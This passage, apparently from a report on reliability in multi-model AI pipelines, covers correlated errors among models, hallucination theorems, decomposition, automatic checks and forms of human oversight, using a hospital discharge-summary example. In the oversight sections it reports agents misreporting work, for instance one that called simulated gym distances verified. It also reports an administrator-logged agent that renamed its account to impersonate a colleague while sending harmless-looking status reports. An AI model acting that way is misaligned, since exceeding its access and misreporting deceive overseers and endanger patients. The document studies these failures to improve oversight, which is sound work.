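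Adding more checkers helps little when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, or 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391). Adding more similar judges cannot raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

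The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member on 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right on about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer and included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But on an easier task, where the panel was right 88.7% of the time, it also performed only as well as about two and a half independent models would have.

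*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) points out that if a system can only choose among its models' answers, as in voting, its accuracy cannot exceed 100% minus the rate at which every model fails at once. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). The average correlation between pairs of models would have predicted only about 2%. In further experiments, the rate was 7.9% for programming tasks and 12.7% for graduate-level science questions without answer options. The counts are small, and the true rates are lower if some official answers are wrong.

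This ceiling only partly applies to decomposition, because decomposition builds new answers instead of choosing among existing ones. If the models can do each part of a problem, a pipeline can solve it even when every model fails to solve the whole problem in one attempt. The ceiling still applies to a vote within any single step.

### What the theorems prove

Several theorems appear to show that hallucinations are unavoidable. The broadest is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). The proof uses a table with a row for every model, at every stage of its training, and a column for every question. It defines the right answer to the first question to differ from the first model's answer, the right answer to the second question to differ from the second model's, and so on down the diagonal. Every model is then wrong at least once. A small change to the construction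 makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

The theorem depends only on a system's inputs and outputs, so it applies to a group of models just as it would to one large model. The same is true of a pipeline of models, so the proof still applies when the task is split.

The proof assumes that every question has exactly one right answer and that a model learns the truth only from examples. It also lets the truth depend on the models. For every model, some possible set of facts makes it wrong, but this doesn't show that the actual facts of medicine do. Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucinations from real models, and that safety-critical decisions need outside aids such as knowledge bases and human control. Whether a particular decision needs them depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm its errors do, and the theorem establishes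 neither. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) distinguishes whether errors exist from how often they occur. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions even if users hardly ever ask any of them.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, estimates a hallucination rate. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Likewise, a calibrated language model gives statements probabilities that match how often they occur, so it must set aside some probability for true statements that were not in its training text. If the facts are arbitrary, such as what a stranger had for lunch, the model cannot distinguish the unseen true statements from the far more numerous false ones, and most of the probability set aside goes to false statements.

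An old statistical method estimates how much probability this is. The share of observations that appear exactly once in a sample is close to the chance that the next observation will be new. Kalai and Vempala show that, apart from small correction terms,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once − miscalibration.

If half of all posts about lunch appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes.

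The result assumes error-free training text, no prompt, and facts that no rule can predict. It does not explain errors in arithmetic or in references that appear many times. *Innovation* (2026) adds that one version of the bound proves nothing once the training text is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen statements.

For the hospital, the theorem's most important limit concerns errors that someone can check against a given text. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that these errors must occur, because a system that can detect them can filter them out. Most statements in a discharge summary can be checked this way. The theorem does not make the invented X-ray or the ibuprofen error inevitable, and a hospital should not accept them as if it did.

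Kalai and colleagues later extended the analysis to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". They compare writing with the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. A model that often fails to tell valid statements from errors will also write errors, at roughly twice the rate or more. For arbitrary facts, they reach the same result as before. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This applies to a base model, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet to be helpful and accurate.

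### Abstaining and its price

A system that may abstain avoids many of these hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It answers what it can look up or compute, says "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinates as long as its database is correct. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers is never wrong, but their theorem applies again as soon as the model answers a question outside its training examples. It does not apply to the database program, whose answers come from a source the theorem does not cover.

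Current models say "I don't know" too rarely, partly because of how developers test them. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for that answer and one gave partial credit. They suggest stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem persists in leading models despite effective remedies such as retrieval and self-checking.

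Abstention rules can reduce hallucinations but also make a model withhold correct answers. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small test of 50 questions on three older models. A set of abstention rules cut hallucinations to between 0% and 4%, but two of the models also refused 10% of the questions they could have answered. If the hospital's system refused at that rate on one answerable instruction per leaflet, staff would have to fill 100 unnecessary gaps a day.

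A model is also unlikely to abstain without some sign that its answer is in doubt. It will probably leave a blank if the patient's weight is missing and its instructions say to look for it, but probably not if two models agree on the printed table or a step has given a correct answer to the wrong question.

### Retrieval, tools and stronger models

Retrieval supplies missing facts by looking up documents and adding them to the prompt, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not apply to a model with outside knowledge. A pharmacy database could show the hospital which prescriptions the patient has collected, but not the aspirin from the supermarket. Kalai and colleagues point out that the model can still guess when the search finds nothing. Retrieval also does not prevent miscalculation.

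Ordinary software is better than a model at calculations such as finding the last day of a course of antibiotics. But the software needs the right start date, and a model may have to find that date in the record.

Stronger models eliminate some hallucinations. When asked in ten trials how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out, checks each letter and counts one. Splitting the task fixes this error because the question contains the answer. When the necessary information is missing from the question, a stronger model can only recognise this more reliably. Kalai and colleagues write in OpenAI's summary of their research that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain, but that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions cannot be answered.

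### Proof as the exception

If an independent check covers everything that matters, it doesn't matter how unreliable the model is. Formal proof comes closest to this. A proof checker is a small program that tests whether each line of a proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. It rejects an invalid proof even if the model guessed, repeated itself or made the same mistake as every other model. Splitting the task is also safe, because if the checker accepts each part and the argument that joins them, the whole statement is proved.

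Anthropic and its partner Theorem applied this to software on a large scale. In October 2026 they announced that the model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, after repairing faults in some of them. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* compares this with the operating-system core seL4, which took experts 20 person-years to verify. One of the new results is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size.

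A proof guarantees only the property it proves. A proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a fixed size, for example, does not cover larger inputs, and a program that never crashes can still compute the wrong result. Someone has to decide whether the proved property is the one users need.

A hospital that wanted proofs about its leaflets would face the same decision. Suppose the team proves that its software never prints a leaflet recommending both apixaban and ibuprofen. A blank leaflet has this property, and so does one that keeps the ibuprofen and drops the apixaban, which would leave the patient without protection against clots. The team might instead prove that every leaflet lists exactly the medicines marked as current in the record. If nobody has updated the printed table, the proof is valid and the patient still takes ibuprofen. A proof checker compares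 the proof with the property the team wrote down, but only people who know how the ward keeps its records can judge whether "marked as current" means "safe to take at home".

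## Dividing the work and checking what passes between steps

The ibuprofen reached the patient's leaflet because step 1 missed a note, the later steps never saw the record, and nobody compared the leaflet with it. A design team can change all of this. It has five decisions to make, in this order:

1. Where to cut the task into steps.
2. What each step may see.
3. How each statement stays tied to its source.
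4. Which automatic checks to run, and where.
5. What happens when a check fails.

### Where to cut

Before choosing where to divide a task, the team should check whether dividing it helps. Bu and colleagues compared their four-step pipelines with a single call to the same model. The single call usually did better, even when the pipeline was re-grounded, meaning that every step could see the original problem. In their main design, the re-grounded pipeline outperformed the single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons. With gemma-4-12B, one of the newest models in the study, a single call solved 86.5% of one set of mathematics problems, while four steps solved 82.0% with re-grounding and 45.0% without it.

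A cut therefore has to provide something that a single call cannot, such as an intermediate result that software can test. A cut after step 2 helps the hospital because software can compare the list of medicines with the record before anyone works out doses. Making dates a separate step also helps, since software can count the days. The cut between steps 1 and 2 is riskier because reconciling the medicines depends on when and why the doctors changed them, and a bare list of facts may include neither.

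Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, describe a risky split of this kind at Trane Technologies, a maker of heating and cooling equipment. GPT-5 planned a software project from a request with many requirements. In the split version, one call extracted the facts from the request and another wrote the plan from those facts alone. A model judge preferred the split version in 34 of 100 runs and the plan written in a single call in 41. The split plans often lacked monitoring, documentation or security work, which the extraction step had dropped. When the writing step also received the original request as a checklist, the judge preferred the split version in eight runs out of ten. The judge was the same model as the writer, and every run used the same request, so the counts are only a rough guide. But the researchers also found the omissions by reading the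 plans.

### What to pass on and what to show again

Bu and colleagues use the term "decomposition tax" for the accuracy a pipeline loses without re-grounding. They measured it on 21 open models, all small by current standards, using 200 problems from each of two sets. The largest loss was 40.5 percentage points. In the main four-step design, the loss was clearly above zero for 17 of 20 models on one set and 16 of 20 on the other.

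Much of the tax depended on the instruction given to a single step. Suppose a problem states that one tank holds 40 litres and another holds 15 litres less, and asks for the total. A step that lists only the quantities and the question passes on "40 litres, 15 litres, total". The next step will probably answer 55, when the right answer is 65. The researchers varied what one step kept and how it wrote this down. In a three-step pipeline, gemma-3-12B lost the following number of percentage points:

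| What the step passes on | Written as prose | Written as a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

The instruction in the top row differs only in asking for "every relationship stated between them". When the output was a list, adding these words reduced the loss for all nine models on one set of problems and for three of four on the other. In the hospital, a relationship would be lost if the list named apixaban and ibuprofen but didn't show that the doctors stopped one because they had started the other. Step 1 should therefore pass on the names of the medicines and what changed, when and why.

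A handoff is lossy when a step passes on a condensed version of what it received. Re-grounding can repair the damage if it is applied to the step that receives the condensed version, which may not be the earliest step. Bu and colleagues tested this in a pipeline whose only lossy handoff was between the second and third steps. Re-grounding the third step worked better than re-grounding the second for all seven models, on both sets of problems. For gemma-3-12B on one set, re-grounding every step gained 25.0 points, re-grounding only the third gained 23.5, and re-grounding only the second lost 2.5. A likely reason is that the second step still has to condense its output, however much information it receives, whereas the third can look up what is missing. In the hospital, this suggests re-grounding step 2, which receives a condensed list from step 1.

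Where a single call had clearly beaten the pipeline, re-grounding recovered a median of 63% of the difference. The gain came from the content of the problem rather than the length of the prompt. Re-grounding didn't help when the researchers blanked out almost every word of the problem, and it helped very little when they showed half the words. Full re-grounding added a median of 17% to the text the models processed, but it could add more with a patient's record, which is far longer than a mathematics problem.

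Bu and colleagues also tried to predict which step would benefit most from re-grounding, but their rule failed on new pipelines, so a team would need to re-ground one step at a time and measure the result. It also has little reason to expect gains of 40 points, because almost all the evidence comes from mathematics, and the tax was smaller in all four comparisons on a task of joining the last letters of words.

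Limiting what each step can see can also have advantages. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had an early Claude model answer 1,200 questions in several ways. It was right 86.0% of the time when it reasoned in a single reply, and 81.8% when it answered subquestions in separate calls that could not see the original question. But when the question came with something that could bias the answer, such as a suggestion from the user, accuracy fell by only 3.6 points with separate calls, compared with 11.3 with a single reply. The final answer also depended more on the written steps. Mistakes planted in those steps changed it about 34% of the time, compared with 10% for a single reply. This dependence makes the steps more useful to check, because checking them achieves little if the model would have given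 the same answer anyway.

These results suggest giving different inputs to steps that write and steps that check. Both need the original material. A checking step also needs the statement it is checking, but probably not the writer's arguments for that statement, which could bias the check.

Full access does not guarantee accuracy either. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran chains in which each model received the original prompt and all earlier answers. In chains of three models, the average hallucination score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. The later models may have removed some true statements along with the false ones.

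### Keeping each statement tied to its source

Re-grounding lets a step look at the record again, but the team also needs to know which part of the record each statement came from. When step 1 passes on "ibuprofen stopped", it can include the reason and the source note's date, author and exact words. Software can then confirm that the note exists and contains those words. The invented X-ray would fail this check because the record has no words to cite for it.

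The ibuprofen error could still pass. The list of home medicines does include ibuprofen, so step 1 could cite the list correctly and still be wrong. A source reference only shows where a statement came from, so to catch this error the software has to collect every entry in the record that names a medicine and flag any entries that contradict each other.

Many fact-checking systems split text into small claims and check each one separately, because a false part is easy to miss in a mostly true statement. *CREDENCE* (2026) points out that strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh a contradiction in the third. Under its rule for combining results, the whole claim fails if the evidence contradicts any part, and remains uncertain if any part is uncertain.

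In practice, splitting claims has had mixed results. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that it made almost no difference for GPT-4 and gave specialised checkers no consistent gain, at two to four times the cost. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) found that the effect depended on the checker. On claims from Wikipedia, the finest splitting raised a weak checker's balanced accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9% but lowered a stronger checker's from 80.0% to 71.1%. Balanced accuracy averages the scores on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing earns 50%.

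Hu and colleagues looked at cases that the checkers judged correctly when whole but incorrectly after they were split. Some pieces had lost their context or a word such as "because". Others contained a vague "he" or "this event", repeated each other, or had changed the meaning. For example, splitting "We stopped her ibuprofen because it can cause bleeding when taken with apixaban" into "We stopped her ibuprofen" and "Ibuprofen can cause bleeding with apixaban" leaves two true statements, but neither tests whether the bleeding risk was the reason for stopping the drug. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into subquestions also reduced accuracy, mainly because some subquestions concerned side issues and drew the model's reasoning away from the main point.

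The evidence shown with each piece also matters. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 rumours from breaking news into 1,169 smaller claims, and people marked the passages that supported or contradicted each one. Splitting improved the final verdicts only when each small claim came with its own passages. Repeating all the evidence after every claim did not improve the verdicts and often made them worse. A team should split a statement only where its parts rest on different sources, keep names and reasons intact, and show each part with its own evidence.

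### Exact checks, source matching and model judges

An automatic check can be ordinary software that compares values, a search for the passage behind a statement, or a model that reads the output and gives a verdict. They suit different errors:

| Check | Use in the hospital | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact software check | Counts seven days from 2 March; compares the medicine list with stored prescriptions | A wrong start date; facts that exist only in free text |
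| Source matching | Finds the note behind each statement | A genuine note that is out of date; similar wording with the opposite meaning |
| Model judge | Asks whether the letter suggests that ibuprofen disturbed her heartbeat | Plausible errors; errors it shares with the writer |

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested two such checks on a pipeline that writes financial reports. The first step extracts figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes the report and the fourth edits it. They planted 346 wrong figures in the first step's output, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. An exact number matcher found 91.9% of the errors right after that step and 67.1% in the final report. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found 72.0% right after the step and 50.9% in the final report. At least one check found 97.7%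 right after the step and 76.3% in the final report, so each caught errors that the other missed.

The comparison favored the matcher, which had the correct figures, while the judge had no source. Without a source, a judge can only assess whether a figure is plausible. Five models tested this way found between 51.4% and 87.0% of the errors in the first step's output. They did better on percentages, where a large change often looks absurd, than on dollar amounts. Someone who doesn't know that a company's costs were $63.1 billion has little reason to doubt $71.2 billion. The hospital's judge should therefore always receive the relevant part of the record.

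A team can also combine the methods in one score. Jamshidi and colleagues matched each claim with reference facts and also asked a model to judge it. Their formula gave more weight to matching when the claims had close and consistent support in the reference facts, and more to the judge when support was weak. For discharge letters, a single score could hide the error that matters most, because "continue ibuprofen" and "stop ibuprofen" differ by only one word and could score as highly similar. A team can avoid this by rejecting any leaflet that fails an exact check of the medicines, whatever the other checks find.

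### Where to place the checks

Singh and Pawar then ran the financial pipeline with no checks, with an exact check at the end, and with the same check at every handoff. All three versions used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Result | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
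| Quality score out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The end check did badly partly because the design included no later step to correct the errors it detected. The difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is probably due to chance. An end check that held back faulty reports would be more useful than these figures suggest.

Early checks are still worthwhile because both the matcher and the judge found fewer errors as the figures passed through the pipeline. In one of the researchers' examples, the second step uses a wrong cost to calculate an 8.3% increase, and the third attributes the increase to supply chain problems. To find the original error then, a checker has to undo the calculation and ignore a convincing explanation.

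Singh and Pawar tried to predict the 16.2% from the performance of each check. The check after step 1 flagged 75.4% of the planted errors, the check after step 2 flagged 51.7%, and the check after step 3 flagged 10.7%. The shares that escaped were therefore 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. If the checks missed errors independently of each other, the share escaping all three would be

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106, or 10.6%.

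In fact, 23.1% of the errors got past all three checks, because the checks mostly missed the same ones. The check after step 1 flagged 261 errors, and the other two together added only five. The researchers attribute the gap between 10.6% and 16.2% to rounding and to numbers that changed form, as when "$71.2 billion" becomes "71.2B". This is consistent with the checks missing the same errors, since software that cannot match a number at one handoff may also fail to match it at the next.

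The final share was 16.2% rather than 23.1% because later steps leave out or rewrite some figures, which removes some errors that no check flagged. Eighty errors escaped every check, but only 56 were still in the final reports, so at least 24 disappeared this way. When there were no checks at all, 39.3% of the planted errors disappeared for the same reason.

Repeating one kind of check therefore adds little, for the same reason that a second model with correlated errors does. But the experiment does not show that a check after step 1 is enough, because the researchers planted every error at that point and the later checks had no new errors to find. In a real pipeline, steps 2 and 3 also introduce errors.

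Report quality fell from 4.44 with the end check to 3.93 with checks at every handoff, but part of this 0.51-point fall may be chance. The end check did not change the reports, yet they scored 0.28 points higher than reports from the version without checks. The rest of the fall came from gaps in the reports. In 87 of the 266 interventions, the wrong figure disappeared but the right one never replaced it. The score measured only whether a report was consistent with itself, so a fluent report built on a false figure could still score well. Only one of the 266 interventions rejected a correct figure, so false alarms do not explain the fall.

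The main limit of the experiment is that the checks had a list of correct figures to compare with. In ordinary use nobody has such a list, and anyone who had one would not need a model to extract the figures. The hospital can use prescriptions and test results as a partial substitute, because its record system stores them in separate fields that software can read without a model. But the reasons for changing a medicine are usually in free text, which an exact check cannot test.

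### Contrary evidence that nobody uses

The ibuprofen error happened even though the record contained the note that contradicted it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, from Villanova University, suggests that this is common when agents fail. The study covers 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents worked together. The median point at which the error behind the failure entered was 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs (72%), something contradicted the error before the failure became visible. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. In one case, an agent assigned to verify distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

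The AI model Claude annotated the runs, and the study gives no figures for agreement with human annotators. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, which allows an indirect comparison. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that mistake 59% of the time. All the runs had failed, so the sample leaves out any run in which an agent noticed the contrary evidence and recovered. The figures describe what failures have in common, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general.

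The annotation also covered which controls could have addressed each error. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have done so in 74% of the runs, and a written statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start, in 67%. Recording the source of each stored fact was most often the most direct remedy, mainly because it would have exposed fabrications. These findings are judgements, since nobody reran the systems with the controls in place. They do suggest that the hospital's team could improve its checker by telling it to search the record for entries that contradict the leaflet, rather than asking whether the record supports it.

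Nobody may act on such evidence partly because it is nobody's job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming task to single agents and to teams of nine, each with a manager and eight coders. The task was to write software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for software that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software written by teams than for software written by single agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point.

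The researchers attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours, only 4 points of the difference remained. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smaller and the behaviours explained less of it. All the agents were Claude models, and a Claude model also annotated their behaviour.

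Giving each coder a reviewer did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did group chat. The best results came from making one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any part of it, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. The hospital's fixed steps have less freedom than these agents but share their weakness, because the leaflet can be dangerous even when every step does its own job correctly. The pipeline needs a final check that compares the finished leaflet with the record and can stop it from going out.

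### When a check fails

A check that only adds a warning may achieve little. In the financial pipeline, the checks attached corrections to wrong figures, with instructions for the next step to use the corrections. The checks caught 76.9% of the planted errors, but the right figure replaced the wrong one in only 54.0% of cases. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the next step's input. If the hospital's software has the right date, it can overwrite the wrong one.

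If the software does not have the right answer, it can run the step again. Repeating it unchanged may reproduce the error, so the new prompt should include the passage that the step missed. Any later step that used the wrong result must also run again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that agents responded to a problem in 34 of the failed runs, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but no response completely removed the false belief or faulty plan behind it. Going back to a saved state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the system would have repeated it after going back.

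Sometimes the right result of a check is "unresolved". Akhter and colleagues found that uncertain verdicts on small claims did much less damage to the final verdict than confident wrong ones. If two entries about ibuprofen conflict and neither has a date, the checker should report the conflict instead of choosing between them. The leaflet should then wait until a member of staff resolves it.

The team must also decide what happens when a check or a step breaks down. In the Villanova study, a content filter cut off 26 of 58 runs of one system, according to a scan of the raw logs that did not depend on Claude's annotation. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The hospital's software should treat a missing result as a failed check and hold back the leaflet.

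### What the checks leave behind

Re-grounding step 2 may lower the hospital's 49 faulty summaries a day, but the team has not measured by how much, so it keeps 49 as its starting point. Suppose each faulty summary contains one consequential error, and the checks together catch about 70% of them:

| Consequential error | Before the checks | Caught | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing medicine | 20 | 18 | 2 |
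| Wrong dose or date | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Missing advice, wrong reason or misleading wording | 19 | 7 | 12 |
| **Total** | **49** | **34** | **15** |

About 15 summaries in 1,000 then still contain a consequential error, assuming the hospital corrects every error it catches. If a third of the caught errors left gaps in the leaflets, as happened in the financial pipeline, about 11 more patients a day would receive a leaflet missing something important. The hospital should therefore hold back a leaflet with a gap, just as it does one with a false statement.

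The checks also create work. If they wrongly flag 2% of the 951 correct summaries, they add 19 false alarms to the 34 real errors, and staff or software must deal with 53 flagged summaries a day. Stricter checks might catch more errors but would usually raise more false alarms.

The checks reduced the number of errors from 49 to 15 and changed the kinds of errors that remained. Before the checks, 30 errors involved medicines, doses or dates, and someone could find most of these by comparing the leaflet with a prescription or a calendar. Only three errors of this kind remained afterwards. The other 12 were mostly missing advice or sentences that read well and contradicted no single entry in the record.

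## Choosing the form of human intervention

To catch the 15 errors a day that get past its automatic checks, the hospital could have a doctor sign every finished summary. People can also set the task, answer questions while the system works, or study its output afterwards. The seven forms of intervention below catch different errors, and many systems need more than one.

### Defining the task and its acceptance criteria

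Before the system writes its first summary, someone decides what it must produce and sets the acceptance criteria, which are the conditions a result must meet before anyone may use it. A useful criterion is specific enough to test, such as "every medicine the patient took at home appears as continued, changed or stopped, with a reason".

With this form of intervention, a person can catch a step that asks the wrong question. In the earlier example, step 2 listed every medicine from home and the ward, so the leaflet told the patient to keep taking a sleeping tablet meant only for her hospital stay. A ward pharmacist who read the instruction for step 2 before launch could have corrected it for every patient. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests that early errors of this kind are common in failed agent runs. In 13 of its 95 runs, the error arose while the system was setting the goal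 and its limits, and in 24 more during planning or delegation.

The person has to know how the ward works and what family doctors need from the letter, and should see real records, including awkward ones. The work takes hours or days at the start and almost no time per case afterwards. It cannot catch a misread note in one patient's record, and a badly chosen criterion affects every case.

### Supplying missing information during a run

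A system that finds a gap can pause and send a question to a person. A nurse can answer "What does the patient weigh?" by weighing the patient, without reading the letter. If two entries about ibuprofen conflict, the doctor who changed the prescription can read both and resolve the conflict. Answering may take only a minute or two, but the letter could be delayed for hours until someone responds.

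Hospital records often lack information that a discharge summary needs. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which doctors checked GPT-4 summaries against the clinical notes. They needed to consult the treating team in 9 of 37 cases during development and in 3 of 9 test cases, because the notes lacked enough information. Doctors rarely record completing a task, and they often leave out advice they received by phone. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Ando and colleagues, in which 39% of the information in discharge summaries came from outside the electronic record.

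The main weakness is that the system has to detect the gap. Nothing in the record indicates that a patient buys aspirin at the supermarket, so the designers would have to include a question about it for every patient. Busy staff may also enter a typical weight just to clear the request.

### Approving before an action

With approval, the system prepares an action, such as sending a letter or paying an invoice, and waits for a person's permission. Signing a finished draft is one form of approval. Approval works best when any error is visible in the action itself.

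*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited for the remaining 81 turns of the run. A person who had to approve the name change would probably have refused.

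The approver needs to see the action exactly as the software will carry it out, along with the source it is based on. The agent's description isn't enough, because it may contain the same mistake as the action. An approval can take a few seconds or many minutes, depending on how much the person checks. If nearly every request is harmless, people may start approving requests without looking. They may also miss a problem that shows only when several small actions are seen together.

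### Deciding independently and then comparing

A person can also decide from the original evidence before seeing the system's answer, so that automation bias cannot affect the first judgement. This can expose a plausible error, such as an instruction to continue ibuprofen, that someone reading a fluent draft might accept.

The person must be able to do the task unaided, and doing so takes as long as ordinary manual work, plus the time needed for the comparison. A team can reduce this work by limiting the independent decision to the most dangerous part of the task. For example, a pharmacist could list the patient's current medicines from the record, and software could compare that list with the output of step 2. Whole letters are less suitable because software cannot easily compare them.

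Independence does not help if the person and the system lack the same fact. It is lost if the person looks at the system's answer first or habitually changes their own answer to match it.

### Settling disagreements between systems

Two models, or a model and ordinary software, can do the same task, with a person reviewing only the cases where they disagree. The reviewer needs to see both answers and the source passages they are based on, and must be free to reject both. If the systems disagreed on 40 of the hospital's 1,000 daily summaries and each took three minutes to settle, the review would take two hours a day.

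The saving comes at the price of shared errors, because a false claim that both systems accept never reaches a person.

### Supervising live with power to stop

Some systems act too quickly for anyone to approve each action. A supervisor can instead watch the system and stop it when it exceeds its limits or when something changes across many cases, for example, when a software update makes half the day's leaflets omit the follow-up dates. Supervision is much less effective against a single wrong sentence in one leaflet.

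The supervisor has to know what normal operation looks like and see the system's actions as well as its reports. The agent that renamed its account kept reporting that it was waiting for a reply, and those reports alone would have looked harmless.

A supervisor has to watch the system for as long as it runs, and their attention is likely to drift when little goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues point out that people need to understand the current situation before they can safely take over. Stopping the system also doesn't undo what it has already done. The renamed account, for example, still had the wrong name when the run ended.

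### Auditing afterwards

An auditor compares completed cases with the full record and, where possible, with what happened next. This often comes too late to help the patient concerned, but it is a good way to find recurring faults, including some that only become visible later, such as a test the family doctor never arranged.

Auditing also takes a lot of time. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* reports that clinicians at Salford Royal Hospital in England graded 1,876 discharge summaries at about 8 minutes 35 seconds each, or 268 hours in total. At that speed, the invented hospital could audit 20 summaries a day in just under three hours. With 15 consequential errors per 1,000 summaries, a random daily sample of 20 would contain one about every three days. A rare error could therefore go unnoticed for months, and even a clear finding changes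 nothing unless someone has the power to alter the pipeline.

### Four questions for choosing

The choice depends mainly on the action and on the position of the person who would intervene.

| Question | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo the action before it does harm? | Yes | An audit with quick correction may be enough |
| | No | A person should approve it or decide independently beforehand |
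| How fast must it happen? | Within seconds | Set limits in advance and supervise live |
| | Within hours or days | There is time for any of the forms |
| Can the person check it against evidence that did not come from the AI? | Yes | Approval can catch errors of fact |
| | No | Provide the evidence first, because a signature adds little |
| Does the person have the authority to refuse? | Yes | They can act on what they find |
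| | No | Give them that authority or choose someone who has it |

A summary of the record written by the same model is not independent evidence. Authority also has to work in practice. Gaube and colleagues write that an overseer needs the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it.

Applied to typical versions of four tasks, the questions lead to different arrangements:

| | Discharge summary | Court filing | Loan refusal | Payment by an agent |
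|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can someone undo it?** | Partly, but a corrected letter may arrive too late | Partly, but the court may already have read it | Partly, but the applicant may have lost the house | Often not |
| **How fast must it happen?** | Within hours | Within days, before a deadline | Within hours or days | Within seconds or by the due date |
| **Independent evidence** | The record, the patient and the ward team | Published judgments | Payslips, bank statements and the applicant | The contract and the supplier |
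| **Who can refuse?** | The discharging doctor | The lawyer who signs | Often unclear | The budget holder, if the software waits |
| **Suitable forms** | Supply missing facts, then approve | Define the legal question, then approve after reading the cited cases | Decide independently, then audit refusals | Set spending limits, then approve larger payments |

The law may require more than the table shows. In the loan example, an officer may need a manager's permission to overrule the system but not to agree with it, which makes agreement the easier choice. An officer who first decides independently records their own view before that pressure applies. The lender should also audit refused applications, because it never learns whether those applicants would have repaid.

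*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that an agent restored to an earlier state can repeat payments it has already made. Ordinary software can recognise a repeated request by its identifying key, but an agent writes the request again, and the new version may not match the old key. A person approving a payment therefore also needs to see recent payments to the same supplier.

### Why signing a finished draft catches so little

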